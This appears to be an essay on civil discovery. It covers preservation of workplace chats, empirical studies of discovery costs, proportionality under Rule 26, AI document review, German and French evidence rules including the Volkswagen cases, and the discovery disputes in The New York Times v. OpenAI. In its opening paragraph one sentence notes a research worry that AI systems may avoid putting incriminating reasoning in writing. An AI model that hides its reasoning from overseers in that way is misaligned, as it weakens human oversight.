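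Stricter rules for chat can also push people toward channels that leave no record. When a Google executive asked in writing whether worries about competition law explained how the company had structured its contracts, a colleague, Jim Kolotouros, replied that this "might be better discussed in person". No preservation rule forbids talking in person, because the rules only require parties to keep the records they make. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that after Google made saving chats its default, some employees formed a WhatsApp group to talk secretly. In *Hickman*, the Supreme Court worried that lawyers would avoid putting things in writing, and researchers have a similar worry about AI systems whose written reasoning counts against them.

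But unrecorded conversation is less convenient than chat, especially for a company with offices around the world, and the participants can be questioned under oath. So a rule that pushes only the most sensitive conversations off the record may still preserve a lot of useful evidence.

The easiest improvement is to find out about deletion early, before many messages are lost. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, revised their standard preservation letters to mention chat tools and disappearing messages explicitly. Private plaintiffs can ask about the same tools at the first planning meeting, including whether employees can switch automatic deletion back on. A false answer would then be strong evidence of intent. If Epic's lawyers had asked Google those questions in the autumn of 2020 and received honest answers, most of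 the lost chats would probably still exist.

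## Measured costs of discovery and the proportionality limit

The party that holds the emails and chats sought in discovery usually has to pay to save, search and read them. Business groups have long argued that this expense is ruinous. In their *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), Lawyers for Civil Justice and two other business groups told the federal rulemakers that litigation costs, and discovery costs in particular, "threaten to exceed the amount at issue in all but the largest cases". One of those groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, blamed plaintiffs' lawyers in *The Centre Cannot Hold* (2010), saying they routinely burden defendants with costly requests.

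Surveys of actual cases have found that discovery costs a few percent of what is at stake in most federal lawsuits. But it is enormously expensive in a few cases, many of them against large companies.

### Ordinary federal cases

The best evidence on ordinary cases comes from the Federal Judicial Center's *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009). Lee and Willging emailed 5,685 lawyers about specific federal cases that had closed in the last quarter of 2008, and 47% replied. The table covers cases with some discovery.

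| | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defense lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Total litigation cost, median | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total litigation cost, 95th percentile | $280,000 | $300,000 |
| Discovery's share of the total, median | 20% | 27% |
| Amount at stake, median | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes, median | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes, 95th percentile | 25% | 30.5% |

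The "stakes" are the gap between the best and worst outcomes the client could reasonably expect. Discovery cost more than the amount at issue in very few of these cases.

Lawyers give much gloomier answers about discovery in general than about particular cases. In a survey by the ABA Section of Litigation, 82% agreed that discovery is too expensive, and their median guess was that it accounts for 70% of the cost of a case that never reaches trial. Lawyers probably remember their worst cases best, so the answers about particular cases deserve more weight.

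The Center's survey also partly tests the theory that defendants settle to escape discovery. Discovery costs seem to add to the pressure to settle but rarely determine whether a case settles. Among lawyers whose cases had settled, 36% on the plaintiffs' side and 40% on the defense side thought these costs had made settlement more likely. But across all the cases with discovery, only 2% to 3% of lawyers said the case would not have settled without them.

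These figures are lawyers' estimates, and an outside lawyer may not know how many hours the client's staff spent looking for files. Lee and Willging left out lawsuits that courts had grouped into multidistrict proceedings, such as large drug cases, where some of the heaviest discovery takes place. They also excluded cases that closed within 60 days and several types that seldom involve discovery. The cases are now 18 years old, and fewer than 40% of those with discovery involved a request for electronic records.

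*Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging, 2010) reports a follow-up regression on what drives the total cost. With other factors held constant, a 1% increase in the stakes went with a 0.25% increase in cost. By that formula, a case with 100 times the stakes costs only about three times as much, so costs are a far larger share of the stakes in a small case. Each dispute over electronic records added about 10%. Clients of firms with more than 500 lawyers paid more than twice as much as clients of lawyers who worked alone, although big firms may also get cases that are harder in ways the regression didn't capture.

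Defendants who only produced electronic records did not have significantly higher costs than defendants in cases where neither side requested them. Defendants who both produced and requested electronic records paid about 17% more. These results don't fit well with the idea that plaintiffs' demands overwhelm defendants, but the analysis relied on the same lawyers' estimates and the same sample.

### The largest companies

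The business groups sent their own survey to the 200 largest American companies, and 37 replied. Its questions about discovery costs covered only "major" cases, in which the company spent more than $250,000 on outside litigation costs. The average discovery cost of such a case ranged from $403,838 in 2005 to $2,993,567 in 2006.

The 2006 figure comes from only four companies. One reported an average of $9,759,900 per case and another $299. Without the highest, the average falls to about $738,000. The 2008 figure of $621,880 came from 20 companies and is more trustworthy, though it covers only cases that were already expensive.

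The companies that replied may also have been unusual. A covering letter from the top lawyers of ExxonMobil, Microsoft, Ford and other companies urged recipients to help "lay a foundation for change" in the rules, so companies with high costs had more reason to answer. Insurers and health care companies made up 30% of respondents but only 13.5% of the companies surveyed, and they spent nearly three times as large a share of their revenue on litigation as the others. Law Department Management Blog's *Wondering about dramatic data on litigation costs in relation to profits* doubted a related claim that litigation consumed about 20% of profits, because the typical company spent only about 0.2% of its revenue on outside litigation.

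In the survey's best-known finding, companies in major cases that went to trial in 2008 produced an average of 4,980,441 pages, and the parties marked only 4,772 as exhibits, or about one page in a thousand. This is good evidence that much of what companies produce is never shown to a jury, but lawyers also use documents to question witnesses, decide which weak claims to drop and decide what to settle for. In the oven case, the page with the engineer's email could justify producing thousands of others, because the bakery couldn't ask for that page alone.

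RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) broke down what eight very large companies spent on producing electronic records. Each company chose at least five cases, which yielded usable data on 57 productions. In the typical case, 73% of the money went on review, in which lawyers read documents to decide what was relevant and what was privileged. Processing the files took 19% and collecting them took 8%. Because the companies volunteered and picked their own cases, RAND warned that the results don't apply to companies in general. There is stronger evidence that review accounts for most of the spending. GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, a draft guide for lawyers and judges, reports a similar split across a decade of studies, even though the studies' costs per document differ tenfold to a hundredfold.

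RAND's percentages exclude the cost of preserving records, which begins before anyone requests them and continues even if no request comes. In a letter to the rulemakers, RAND (2011) reported that some of the eight companies believed preservation cost them more than production, but most had never tracked their preservation costs. Hubbard (2014), in *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report*, calculated that the largest companies in his sample would each save over $1 million a year if employees spent 3% less time on legal holds. That implies each company spends more than $33 million a year on legal holds in employee time alone.

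Companies collected and reviewed slightly less than half of what they preserved. Hubbard concluded that they could preserve less with little or no harm to lawsuits. That is plausible for old backup tapes, but the harm depends on who chooses what to delete. When Google's employees made that choice, some turned chat history off for their most sensitive conversations.

### How a low median and a high average can both be true

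The two camps cite such different numbers partly because they measure different parts of the same distribution. Here is an invented set of 100 lawsuits.

| Number of cases | Discovery cost of each | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $900,000 |
| 9 | $300,000 | $2,700,000 |
| 1 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

The median case costs $5,000, and the average is $139,000. An average of $1.27 million is also correct, but it covers only cases above $250,000, the only ones the business groups counted when they measured discovery costs.

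Halving discovery costs in the 90 cheapest cases would save $600,000, the same amount as a 6% cut in the most expensive case. A general restriction would therefore take evidence away from many litigants to save relatively little money. It makes more sense to let judges limit discovery case by case, which is roughly what the federal rules do.

### What Rule 26(b)(1) requires

Since December 2015, Rule 26(b)(1) has limited requests to material that is "proportional to the needs of the case", which judges decide by weighing six factors. Judges had been able to use factors similar to most of these to limit excessive requests since 1983, but the 2015 amendment moved them into the definition of what a party may request. It also added one, the parties' relative access to the information, which usually favors the side with fewer documents.

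Under the rulemakers' official note, the party resisting a request should explain the burden in specifics, because it knows more about that burden. A standard objection that the request is "disproportionate" isn't enough. The requesting party should explain why the information matters. Neither has to prove all six factors, and the judge must weigh them even if the parties argue badly. Utah's state courts went further and made the requesting party show that production is necessary, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*.

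Suppose the oven case is worth $200,000 and the bakery asks for every message about the valve from twelve employees over five years. The request covers 60,000 documents. If review costs $1 per document and makes up 68% of the total cost, as in the GW Law guide, producing them costs about $88,000.

| Factor | In the oven case | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | A faulty valve could burn down other kitchens | Bakery |
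| Amount in controversy | The search would cost 44% of the $200,000 at stake | Manufacturer |
| Relative access to information | The manufacturer holds nearly all the records about the valve | Bakery |
| Parties' resources | The manufacturer can afford the search more easily than the bakery could | Bakery |
| Importance of the discovery to the issues | Engineers' messages are central, but those of sales staff probably aren't | Depends on the employee |
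| Burden against likely benefit | Most of the cost comes from employees who had little to do with the valve | Manufacturer, for most of the request |

Three factors favor the bakery, two favor the other side, and one is undecided, but judges don't decide by counting factors. The sensible ruling is to narrow the request. Suppose four employees designed the valve or handled complaints about it, and their messages from the last two years amount to 6,000 documents. Searching those would cost about $8,800, or 4.4% of the stakes, which is close to the median for defendants in the Center's survey.

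In the earlier settlement example, the engineer's email raised the settlement by $60,000. If the narrow search has a 40% chance of finding such a document, it prevents an expected error of $24,000 at a cost of $8,800. If the rest of the request adds a 5% chance, it prevents an expected error of $3,000 at a cost of about $79,000.

The weak point is the probabilities, which are invented here and which a real judge would have to guess. The manufacturer knows far more about them than the bakery, and it benefits if the judge guesses low. A judge can reduce the guesswork by first ordering the narrow search and a random sample from the other eight employees, then widening the search if anything turns up.

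### Who pays

The judge could also let the bakery have the wider search at its own expense. In *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), the Supreme Court presumed that the party answering a request pays the cost of answering, but allowed judges to make the requester pay when the burden is undue. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* illustrates why a party might want the requester to pay, citing one side's estimate in *Rowe Entertainment v. William Morris Agency* that answering a single request could cost as much as $9.75 million.

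Since 2015, Rule 26(c) has explicitly allowed judges to allocate the expense of discovery, although the official note says this should not become routine. Such allocation was rare before then. The companies in the 2010 survey reported more than 743 disputes over electronic discovery between 2004 and 2009, and a judge shifted the cost in one of them.

The business groups wanted every party to pay for the discovery it requests. This would discourage wasteful requests, since the bakery would be unlikely to spend $79,000 on a 5% chance. But the bakery would also have to pay $8,800 for the worthwhile search, when half of the plaintiffs in the Center's survey spent $15,000 or less on their whole case. Cooter and Rubinfeld's proposal, under which the requester pays only the costs above a set limit, would preserve the cheaper search and still discourage the expensive one.

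### The fear that the rule would protect defendants

Critics of the 2015 amendment feared that defendants would call any awkward request disproportionate and leave plaintiffs to argue for it in court. The danger seemed greatest in cases such as employment discrimination, where the money at stake may be small and the employer has most of the evidence. In *The Narrative of Costs, The Cost of Narrative*, Reinert (2018) argued more broadly that reformers had used poorly supported claims about cost to justify rules that reduce access to justice.

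The Center's 2009 survey gives this concern some support. Even before the amendment, 36% of plaintiffs' lawyers said that discovery had produced too little information in their case, and 7.5% said too much. Defense lawyers also chose "too little" about twice as often as "too much", so most lawyers on both sides did not report excessive discovery in their case.

Evidence about what happened after the amendment is weaker. In February 2019, researchers at Duke sent similar questions to lawyers whose federal cases had closed in late 2018. Only 91 replied, and the Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) warns that this is too few to support conclusions. Even with a larger sample, it would have been hard to separate the new rule's effects from those of a decade of changes in technology. The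 survey therefore can't show whether the amendment saved money or helped defendants hide evidence.

### What AI review does to the price

Review is expensive because it takes lawyers' time, which has risen in price faster than inflation for generations, according to the Niskanen Center (2026). People also can't read much faster. RAND found that the highest claimed speed for unaided review was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. It calculated that review costs would have to fall by three-quarters to match the cost of processing, and thought software might achieve this.

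Language models now appear to save far more time than that. In the Redgrave test on about 45,000 documents, the human team needed 1,123 hours and the language-model review needed 18. Spread over the whole collection, that is about 90 seconds per document against 1.4 seconds. If the team earned $60 an hour and a senior lawyer at $600 an hour supervised the model, labor would cost $1.50 per document for the team and 24 cents for the model. (These hourly rates are assumptions, and the figures leave out software fees and any later check for privilege.)

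Vendors advertise much larger savings. Everlaw's *Ediscovery Costs in 2026* (2026) contrasts RAND's figure of $18,000 to take a gigabyte through review in 2012 with current software prices of around $25 per 100 gigabytes. But RAND's figure includes labor and the newer one covers only software, so the comparison is little help in estimating the cost of reviewing a document.

If the cost of review in the oven case fell from $1 to 24 cents per document, the wide request would still cost about $43,000, because collecting and processing the files would cost as much as before. That is less than half the original cost but more than a fifth of the amount at stake. The narrow request would cost about $4,300. Since proportionality depends on cost, judges should allow broader requests as review gets cheaper, and should no longer accept objections based on the old cost of reading everything by hand.

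### Cost and value

These studies measure what discovery costs but not how many wrong outcomes it prevents. Lee and Willging came closest by asking lawyers whether discovery had made the result of the case fairer. Among plaintiffs' lawyers, 45% agreed and 12% disagreed. Among defense lawyers, 39% agreed and 14% disagreed. The rest had no opinion or couldn't say. This is mildly encouraging, but a lawyer's view of a fair result probably depends on who won, and neither side knows what the other successfully hid.

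Some of discovery's benefits also go to people outside the lawsuit. Shareholders who sued Disney's directors over a $140 million payment to a departing executive lost at trial in 2005, but Disney and other companies changed how their boards worked after seeing what the documents revealed, a benefit the verdict does not reflect. A manufacturer that expects an opponent to read its engineers' warnings may also fix a faulty valve sooner, and the fires this prevents would not appear in any survey of lawsuits.

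Settlements hide most of the remaining effect. If the narrow search in the oven case found the engineer's email, and the email corrected a $60,000 error, the manufacturer's accounts would show only the $8,800 spent, and the court's records would show only a settled case with no exhibits.

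## Judge-led evidence gathering in civil-law countries

Most of continental Europe has civil-law systems, which grew out of written codes and give judges more of the work that American lawyers do. In Germany, a court can decide a lawsuit without either side searching its files for the other. Baker McKenzie's *Discovery* describes German law as having no formal discovery and only a very restricted duty to produce documents. This avoids most of the review costs that American companies complain about, but it makes a claim hard to prove when only the defendant knows what happened. German courts then require the defendant to explain what happened, and accept the claimant's account if the defendant doesn't. France and the European Union have gone further by giving claimants limited ways to get the defendant's documents.

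### The oven case in a German court

Suppose the bakery is in Leipzig and sues the oven manufacturer there. Its complaint must include much more than an American one. WIPO's *Gathering of information* explains that the parties must present all the relevant facts and evidence themselves, and that the court, with a few exceptions, can't look for more. So the bakery's lawyer has to describe how the valve stuck and offer proof of each point the manufacturer is likely to dispute. To offer a witness, the lawyer must name the person and the facts the witness will address. The lawyer can name the fire investigator, but not the engineer who warned his manager, because the lawyer has never heard of the engineer.

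The manufacturer must answer each allegation. Section 138 of the German code of civil procedure requires both sides to state the facts completely and truthfully, and treats any allegation a party doesn't dispute as admitted. A party may plead ignorance only of events it neither took part in nor witnessed. If the bakery alleges that someone warned the manufacturer about the valve, the manufacturer can't deny it if it knows about the email, and a deliberate lie could be criminal fraud. But the bakery has no reason to make that allegation. The duty of completeness bars a party from misleading the court by telling half the story, and German judges have not turned it into a duty to supply the opponent's case.

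From here on, the judge runs the inquiry. *Legal Evidence in Germany* translates the main provisions into English, including the judge's duty to discuss the facts and the law with the parties, ask questions and get them to fill gaps in their accounts. The judge decides which of the evidence on offer matters and chooses the expert, whereas each side in an American case usually hires its own. In the oven case, the judge would probably start by having an engineer inspect the burnt valve. If the valve turned out to be sound, the case might end without anyone reading emails.

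Witnesses first tell the judge what they know in their own words. The judge asks follow-up questions, and then the lawyers may ask theirs. There are no depositions, so the bakery's lawyer cannot question the manufacturer's staff before the hearing to look for new information. If doubts remain, the judge can question the parties themselves, even if neither side asks.

### Asking for a document

The bakery has two ways to demand a document, and both require it to know what it is looking for. The older one, in sections 421 to 427, normally requires a legal right to the document. Härting's *§ 421 ZPO or how do I succeed in providing evidence by* gives the example of a right arising from a duty to render accounts. The bakery has no such right to the manufacturer's internal mail. Even without one, a party can demand a document that its opponent has relied on in the case.

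Section 142, broadened in 2002, lets the judge order a party or an outsider to produce a document that either side has referred to. According to Baker McKenzie, the document must be specific and must bear on a disputed fact that could affect the outcome. The party with the burden of proof must also have set out its case adequately without the document. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, has ruled that judges must not order production just to extract information. A German judge would therefore refuse as exploratory the American request for all communications about the valve sticking, leaking or failing. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar "fishing expedition" objection in *Hickman*.

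If a party defies a valid order to produce a document, section 427 lets the judge accept the opponent's account of what the document contains. The party usually faces no fine. A similar rule applies if a party destroys a document to keep it out of the case. The code treats electronic files as objects for inspection, and if a party obstructs the inspection without good reason, the judge may accept the opponent's allegations about the file.

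A party's silence is good evidence against it when everyone knows it has the document, as in the disclosure models. If the manufacturer's brochure mentions a valve test, the bakery can allege that the test went badly and challenge the manufacturer to produce the results. The bakery can't do the same with the engineer's email, because it doesn't know what the email says.

### Langbein's case for the German judge

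The American legal scholar John Langbein wrote the best-known defense of this system, "The German Advantage in Civil Procedure", in 1985. He accepted that lawyers should argue for their clients but objected to their control over gathering the facts. An American trial is one continuous event, so lawyers must prepare in advance for every issue that might come up. A German judge can hear evidence on one issue, stop, and schedule another hearing if needed. In a passage quoted in *El proceso civil en Alemania y en los* (2012), Langbein wrote that this gives people little reason to be nervous, because no single hearing has to settle the case.

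If inspecting the valve has an even chance of ending the oven case, inspecting it first halves the expected cost of any later document search. Langbein also expected German procedure to produce better evidence, because German lawyers don't rehearse witnesses and a court-appointed expert has no client to please.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that much of John Langbein's description of German procedure was inaccurate and that comparisons like his needed more detail. In 1987, Samuel Gross had doubted that German courts were more accurate than American ones, and argued that slow, expensive litigation has some value because it discourages people from suing. That is a poor defense of discovery, since the expense also discourages people with good claims and favors whoever can afford to wait.

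Another objection is that a judge who directs the inquiry may settle on a theory early and then look for evidence that confirms it. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, cites a 1972 experiment that gives this some support. The researchers first biased people playing judges against one party, and an adversarial presentation left them less biased than an inquisitorial one did. But without suitable safeguards, questioning by lawyers can also make a court's decisions worse. Fluet and Lanzi reach this result in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, which models a court where each side gathers evidence and chooses what to reveal, and a cross-examiner can try to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something.

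Langbein was probably right that American lawyers gather too much evidence too early. His argument is much weaker when only the defendant knows the facts, because a judge can choose only from the evidence that someone has offered.

### What Volkswagen had to explain

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how both systems handle such a case. The company's EA189 diesel engines had software that recognized an official emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, so the cars emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the test.

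Civil discovery did not expose Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software in the United States either. Researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road and reported the excess emissions in 2014. American regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software. Car owners sued, and their lawyers obtained millions of pages of company documents. By June 2016 Volkswagen had agreed to a settlement that covered about 475,000 cars and was worth up to $14.7 billion, including money for environmental programs.

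The most detailed public account came from the criminal case. When Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, it accepted a statement of facts describing how supervisors had approved the software and how employees had deleted thousands of documents in August 2015 after learning that a legal hold was coming. Discovery was one of several pressures on the company, so the speed of the American settlement is weak evidence of what discovery can do alone.

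German buyers had much less evidence. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 252/19* (2020), the claimant had bought a used VW Sharan for €31,490 in January 2014. To win damages for intentional harm, he had to show that a board member or someone else senior enough to represent the company had known about the software. He had Volkswagen's public admission and an order from the German vehicle regulator, but neither identified who had made the decision. Volkswagen answered that its investigation had so far produced no findings that any board member knew.

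The court held that this answer was too thin. It applied what German lawyers call the secondary burden of explanation, which works in four steps:

1. The claimant gives enough indications that the allegation may be true. The buyer pointed out that the software was a worldwide strategic choice that exposed the whole group, and the people who made it, to serious legal risks. It was hard to believe that the board had known nothing.
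2. The court asks who can know more. The burden shifts only if the claimant has no closer knowledge and no way to get it, while the opponent knows the essential facts and can reasonably be expected to give details.
3. The opponent must then explain, and must investigate first if that is reasonable. Volkswagen should have stated what inquiries it had made and what they had found.
4. If the explanation is inadequate, the court treats the allegation as admitted.

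Volkswagen had not even described who was responsible for what at the time, or who reported to whom. It accused the court of allowing a fishing expedition. The judges replied that the secondary burden necessarily makes a party reveal facts that its opponent could not otherwise have learned. Volkswagen also argued that the buyer could have called its former board members as witnesses. The court noted that people facing possible prosecution can refuse to testify, so calling them would have given the buyer no evidence.

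The buyer's second allegation closely resembles the oven case. He claimed that in 2011 a technician had warned the head of engine development about illegal practices. The court treated this as admitted too, because Volkswagen was not entitled to answer that it didn't know. Unlike the bakery, though, the buyer had somehow heard about the warning.

The buyer returned the car and got back €25,616, the price minus a deduction for the distance he had driven. Autoflotte's *BGH zum VW-Abgasskandal* (2020) reports that, by Volkswagen's count, about 60,000 similar lawsuits were still pending in the lower courts. The ruling made them easier to win. That July, the court set aside a decision against another buyer and sent the case back, according to a summary by the legal publisher Haufe. The Bundesgerichtshof (2021) later confirmed that a buyer doesn't have to name the person responsible inside the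 manufacturer.

In *VI ZR 505/19* (2021), a case against Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that judges can't establish deliberate deception by combining what different employees knew. They also can't attribute one company's knowledge to another just because both belong to the same group. A company whose knowledge is scattered among many people may therefore escape liability for intentional harm, even if it explains itself fully.

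The secondary burden let courts decide who should pay without finding out who had approved the software. As with an adverse inference, a company that would lose by explaining honestly risks little by staying vague. Volkswagen could lose tens of thousands of lawsuits this way without producing a single internal email. Establishing individual responsibility took much longer. In May 2025, nearly ten years after the admission, a criminal court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers.

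The bakery might still win in Leipzig without the email. Since a 1968 ruling about contaminated chicken vaccine, German law has generally required a manufacturer to disprove fault once the victim shows that a defective product caused the harm. If the court's expert finds that the valve was defective when the oven left the factory, the bakery doesn't need to prove that anyone had been warned. This shift in the burden of proof makes some hidden documents unnecessary, but it doesn't help when nobody can tell whether the product was defective, for example because the fire destroyed the valve.

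### A French search before the lawsuit

French law deals more directly with a document that the claimant has never seen. Under Article 145 of the code of civil procedure, anyone with a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence before a lawsuit can ask a judge to order an investigation. The judge can grant the order without first hearing from the other side if warning that side would defeat the purpose, for instance because it might delete its files.

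If the manufacturer were in Lyon, the bakery could use the fire report to show that a dispute was likely. It might then get an order sending a court-appointed officer to the manufacturer's offices to search two years of the engineers' email for the word "valve". The officer, often with a computer expert, would copy the matching messages. The manufacturer could challenge the order afterwards, and the judge could keep the copies sealed while deciding whether they contained trade secrets.

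This could find the engineer's email even though the bakery doesn't know it exists. It also corrects a weakness of American discovery, in which the party with the most to hide normally conducts the search. But the French officer searches only once, using words chosen in advance by someone who hasn't seen the files. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had better information and still found only a fifth of the relevant documents. French judges also reject general searches and require limits on subject and period.

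### Two experiments on finding facts

Defenders of the adversary system often claim that a lawyer working for a client searches harder than one working for the court. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students. The students acted as lawyers in a criminal case about a man who had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified self-defense.

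The researchers told half the students to win for a client, and those students' pay depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, and each extra fact cost more than the last. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of these facts favored the student's side. Afterwards, the students chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The table gives the average number of facts they bought.

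| Share of facts favoring the student's side | Working for the court | Working for a client |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Students with a client bought 28% more facts when the evidence was going against them, but otherwise they searched no harder than students working for the court.

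The two groups differed far more in what they told the judge. Students working for the court passed on nearly the same mix of good and bad facts that they had found, while students with a client left out almost everything that hurt the client. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on partisans to be candid, although these students had no duty to disclose and faced no penalty for leaving things out.

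When two partisan students faced each other, their omissions partly canceled out. If the facts they had found were evenly balanced, so were the facts that reached the judge. If the facts split 25–75 against one side, that side's lawyer searched harder, which shifted the split to about 36–64. Pairs working for the court left it at 25–75. The shift improves accuracy if the first facts were unrepresentative and reduces it if they were a fair sample. Partisan pairs did not give the judge a larger number of different facts.

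The worst arrangement set a partisan against a student working for the court. The facts that reached the judge then favored the partisan's client every time, for example 60–40 when the original facts were even. The researchers formed these pairs afterwards by matching students who had worked separately. A duty of candor that only one side obeys could have a similar effect.

The experiment measured how hard people search for facts they can buy, and the experimenter sold to everyone. Partisans with weak cases searched hardest. The bakery's lawyer is in that position, but his effort is useless if the manufacturer can refuse to hand over its evidence.

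In a second experiment, first published in 2000, Block, Parker and colleagues compared procedure controlled by the parties with procedure controlled by a judge (*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, 2010). They measured how often hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. Judge-led procedure did better when the information was "private", meaning roughly that one side knew the hidden fact and the other had no clue about it. Party-led procedure did better when the information was "correlated", so that each side could partly infer what the other was hiding from what it knew itself.

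This result counts less against discovery than it first seems to, because a party that has a clue can ask sharper questions than a judge, and discovery provides clues. The engineer's email is private information, but once the bakery's lawyer can ask who handles complaints about valves, he has a clue to work from. The result is a better argument against leaving an uninformed party to ask questions without any documents. It also doesn't clearly support German practice, because a German judge depends on the parties to say what evidence exists.

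### European disclosure rules and American help

The European Union has gradually added rights to obtain documents in areas where defendants hold most of the evidence. Its 2014 directive on antitrust damages helps victims of price-fixing, who rarely have access to a cartel's internal records. A claimant who makes a plausible case from the facts reasonably available can ask a court to order disclosure of particular items or narrowly defined categories. Allowing categories is an important change for Germany, because a claimant can describe a kind of document without identifying a single example. In a 2022 case about truck prices, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that judges can also make a company compile new documents from information it holds.

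Courts must be able to penalize a party that destroys evidence or refuses to produce it, including by presuming the disputed point against that party. But they may never order disclosure of the confessions that cartel members submit to regulators in return for lower fines, because people might then stop writing them, the same concern as in *Hickman*.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies a similar approach to defective products, including software and AI systems. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption is stronger than section 427 because the claimant doesn't have to allege what the missing document contains. Member states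 have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that enter the market after that date.

The directive would not help the bakery, however, because it compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Someone who had bought the same oven for a home kitchen could use the directive to ask for records about the valve.

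A 2023 German law on collective consumer lawsuits lets judges fine a party up to €250,000 for refusing to produce evidence, which they normally can't do in ordinary cases. Since April 2025, German civil courts have also been able to classify trade secrets in a lawsuit as confidential, which weakens one common excuse for withholding documents. Neither change creates a general right to search an opponent's files.

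A German claimant can sometimes get that right in the United States. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code allows a federal court to order a person or company in its district to provide testimony or documents for use in a foreign court. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that this applies even if the foreign court couldn't order the same evidence itself. The American judge still has discretion, and can consider whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence, and how burdensome the request is. After the Supreme Court ruled for AMD, the trial court used that discretion to deny AMD's request.

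The German medical company Heraeus sued its American competitor Biomet in Germany for using Heraeus's trade secrets to make bone cement. German procedure gave Heraeus little access to Biomet's files, but in 2011 a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed it to seek the documents in Indiana, where Biomet was based. Heraeus used them in Germany, and in 2014 an appeals court in Frankfurt ruled largely in its favor. The Leipzig bakery could try the same thing if its oven's manufacturer were based in Texas, but not if the manufacturer had no presence in the United States.

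## The fight over ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright case in Manhattan has tested how far American discovery reaches into the records of AI systems. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein together in April 2025. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, and the parties can file objections to her orders with Stein.

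The Times and the other news publishers wanted the training data and ChatGPT's output logs, which store what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. When logging is on, software records every exchange, whereas a company's emails contain only what employees chose to write down. But the logs are hard to produce because there are tens of billions of conversations, many contain the secrets of people outside the lawsuit, and the system routinely erases some of them. The publishers got a usable sample of 20 million conversations in January 2026, 20 months after they first asked for logs.

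### Searching the training data in a locked room

In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing which of its articles OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data. At a hearing that September, its lawyer told Wang that OpenAI did "not currently have tools" to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in one room in San Francisco, and Wang ordered it to set one up. The publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions gives this history (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The publishers needed the whole dataset because they were suing over particular articles, and a sample could only have shown roughly how common the copying was.

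By mid-November 2024 the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software), according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence* (2024). On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results stored on one of them. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders. In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), the publishers wrote that without the names and folders, they could not tell from the files where OpenAI had used the copied articles to build its models.

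OpenAI disputes that it destroyed anything. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folders on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been storing its work, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. On either account, OpenAI's training data survived and the publishers lost their own work, because they had to keep it on a computer that their opponent controlled. A backup that only the publishers could access would have made the accident trivial. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

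### The pirated books that OpenAI deleted

OpenAI had deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which contained books from the pirate library LibGen, so the datasets could no longer be inspected. Authors who are also suing OpenAI wanted to know why it deleted them, because a company that knew it was breaking copyright law can owe much higher damages. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because it had stopped using them, and later claimed that all its reasons were privileged.

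OpenAI employees had discussed the deletion on Slack, a workplace chat service. In autumn 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce many of these messages. She noted in her order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), that a lawyer's only contribution to one document was to rename the Slack channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Like Apple's labels, the renaming did not turn the employees' conversation into legal advice.

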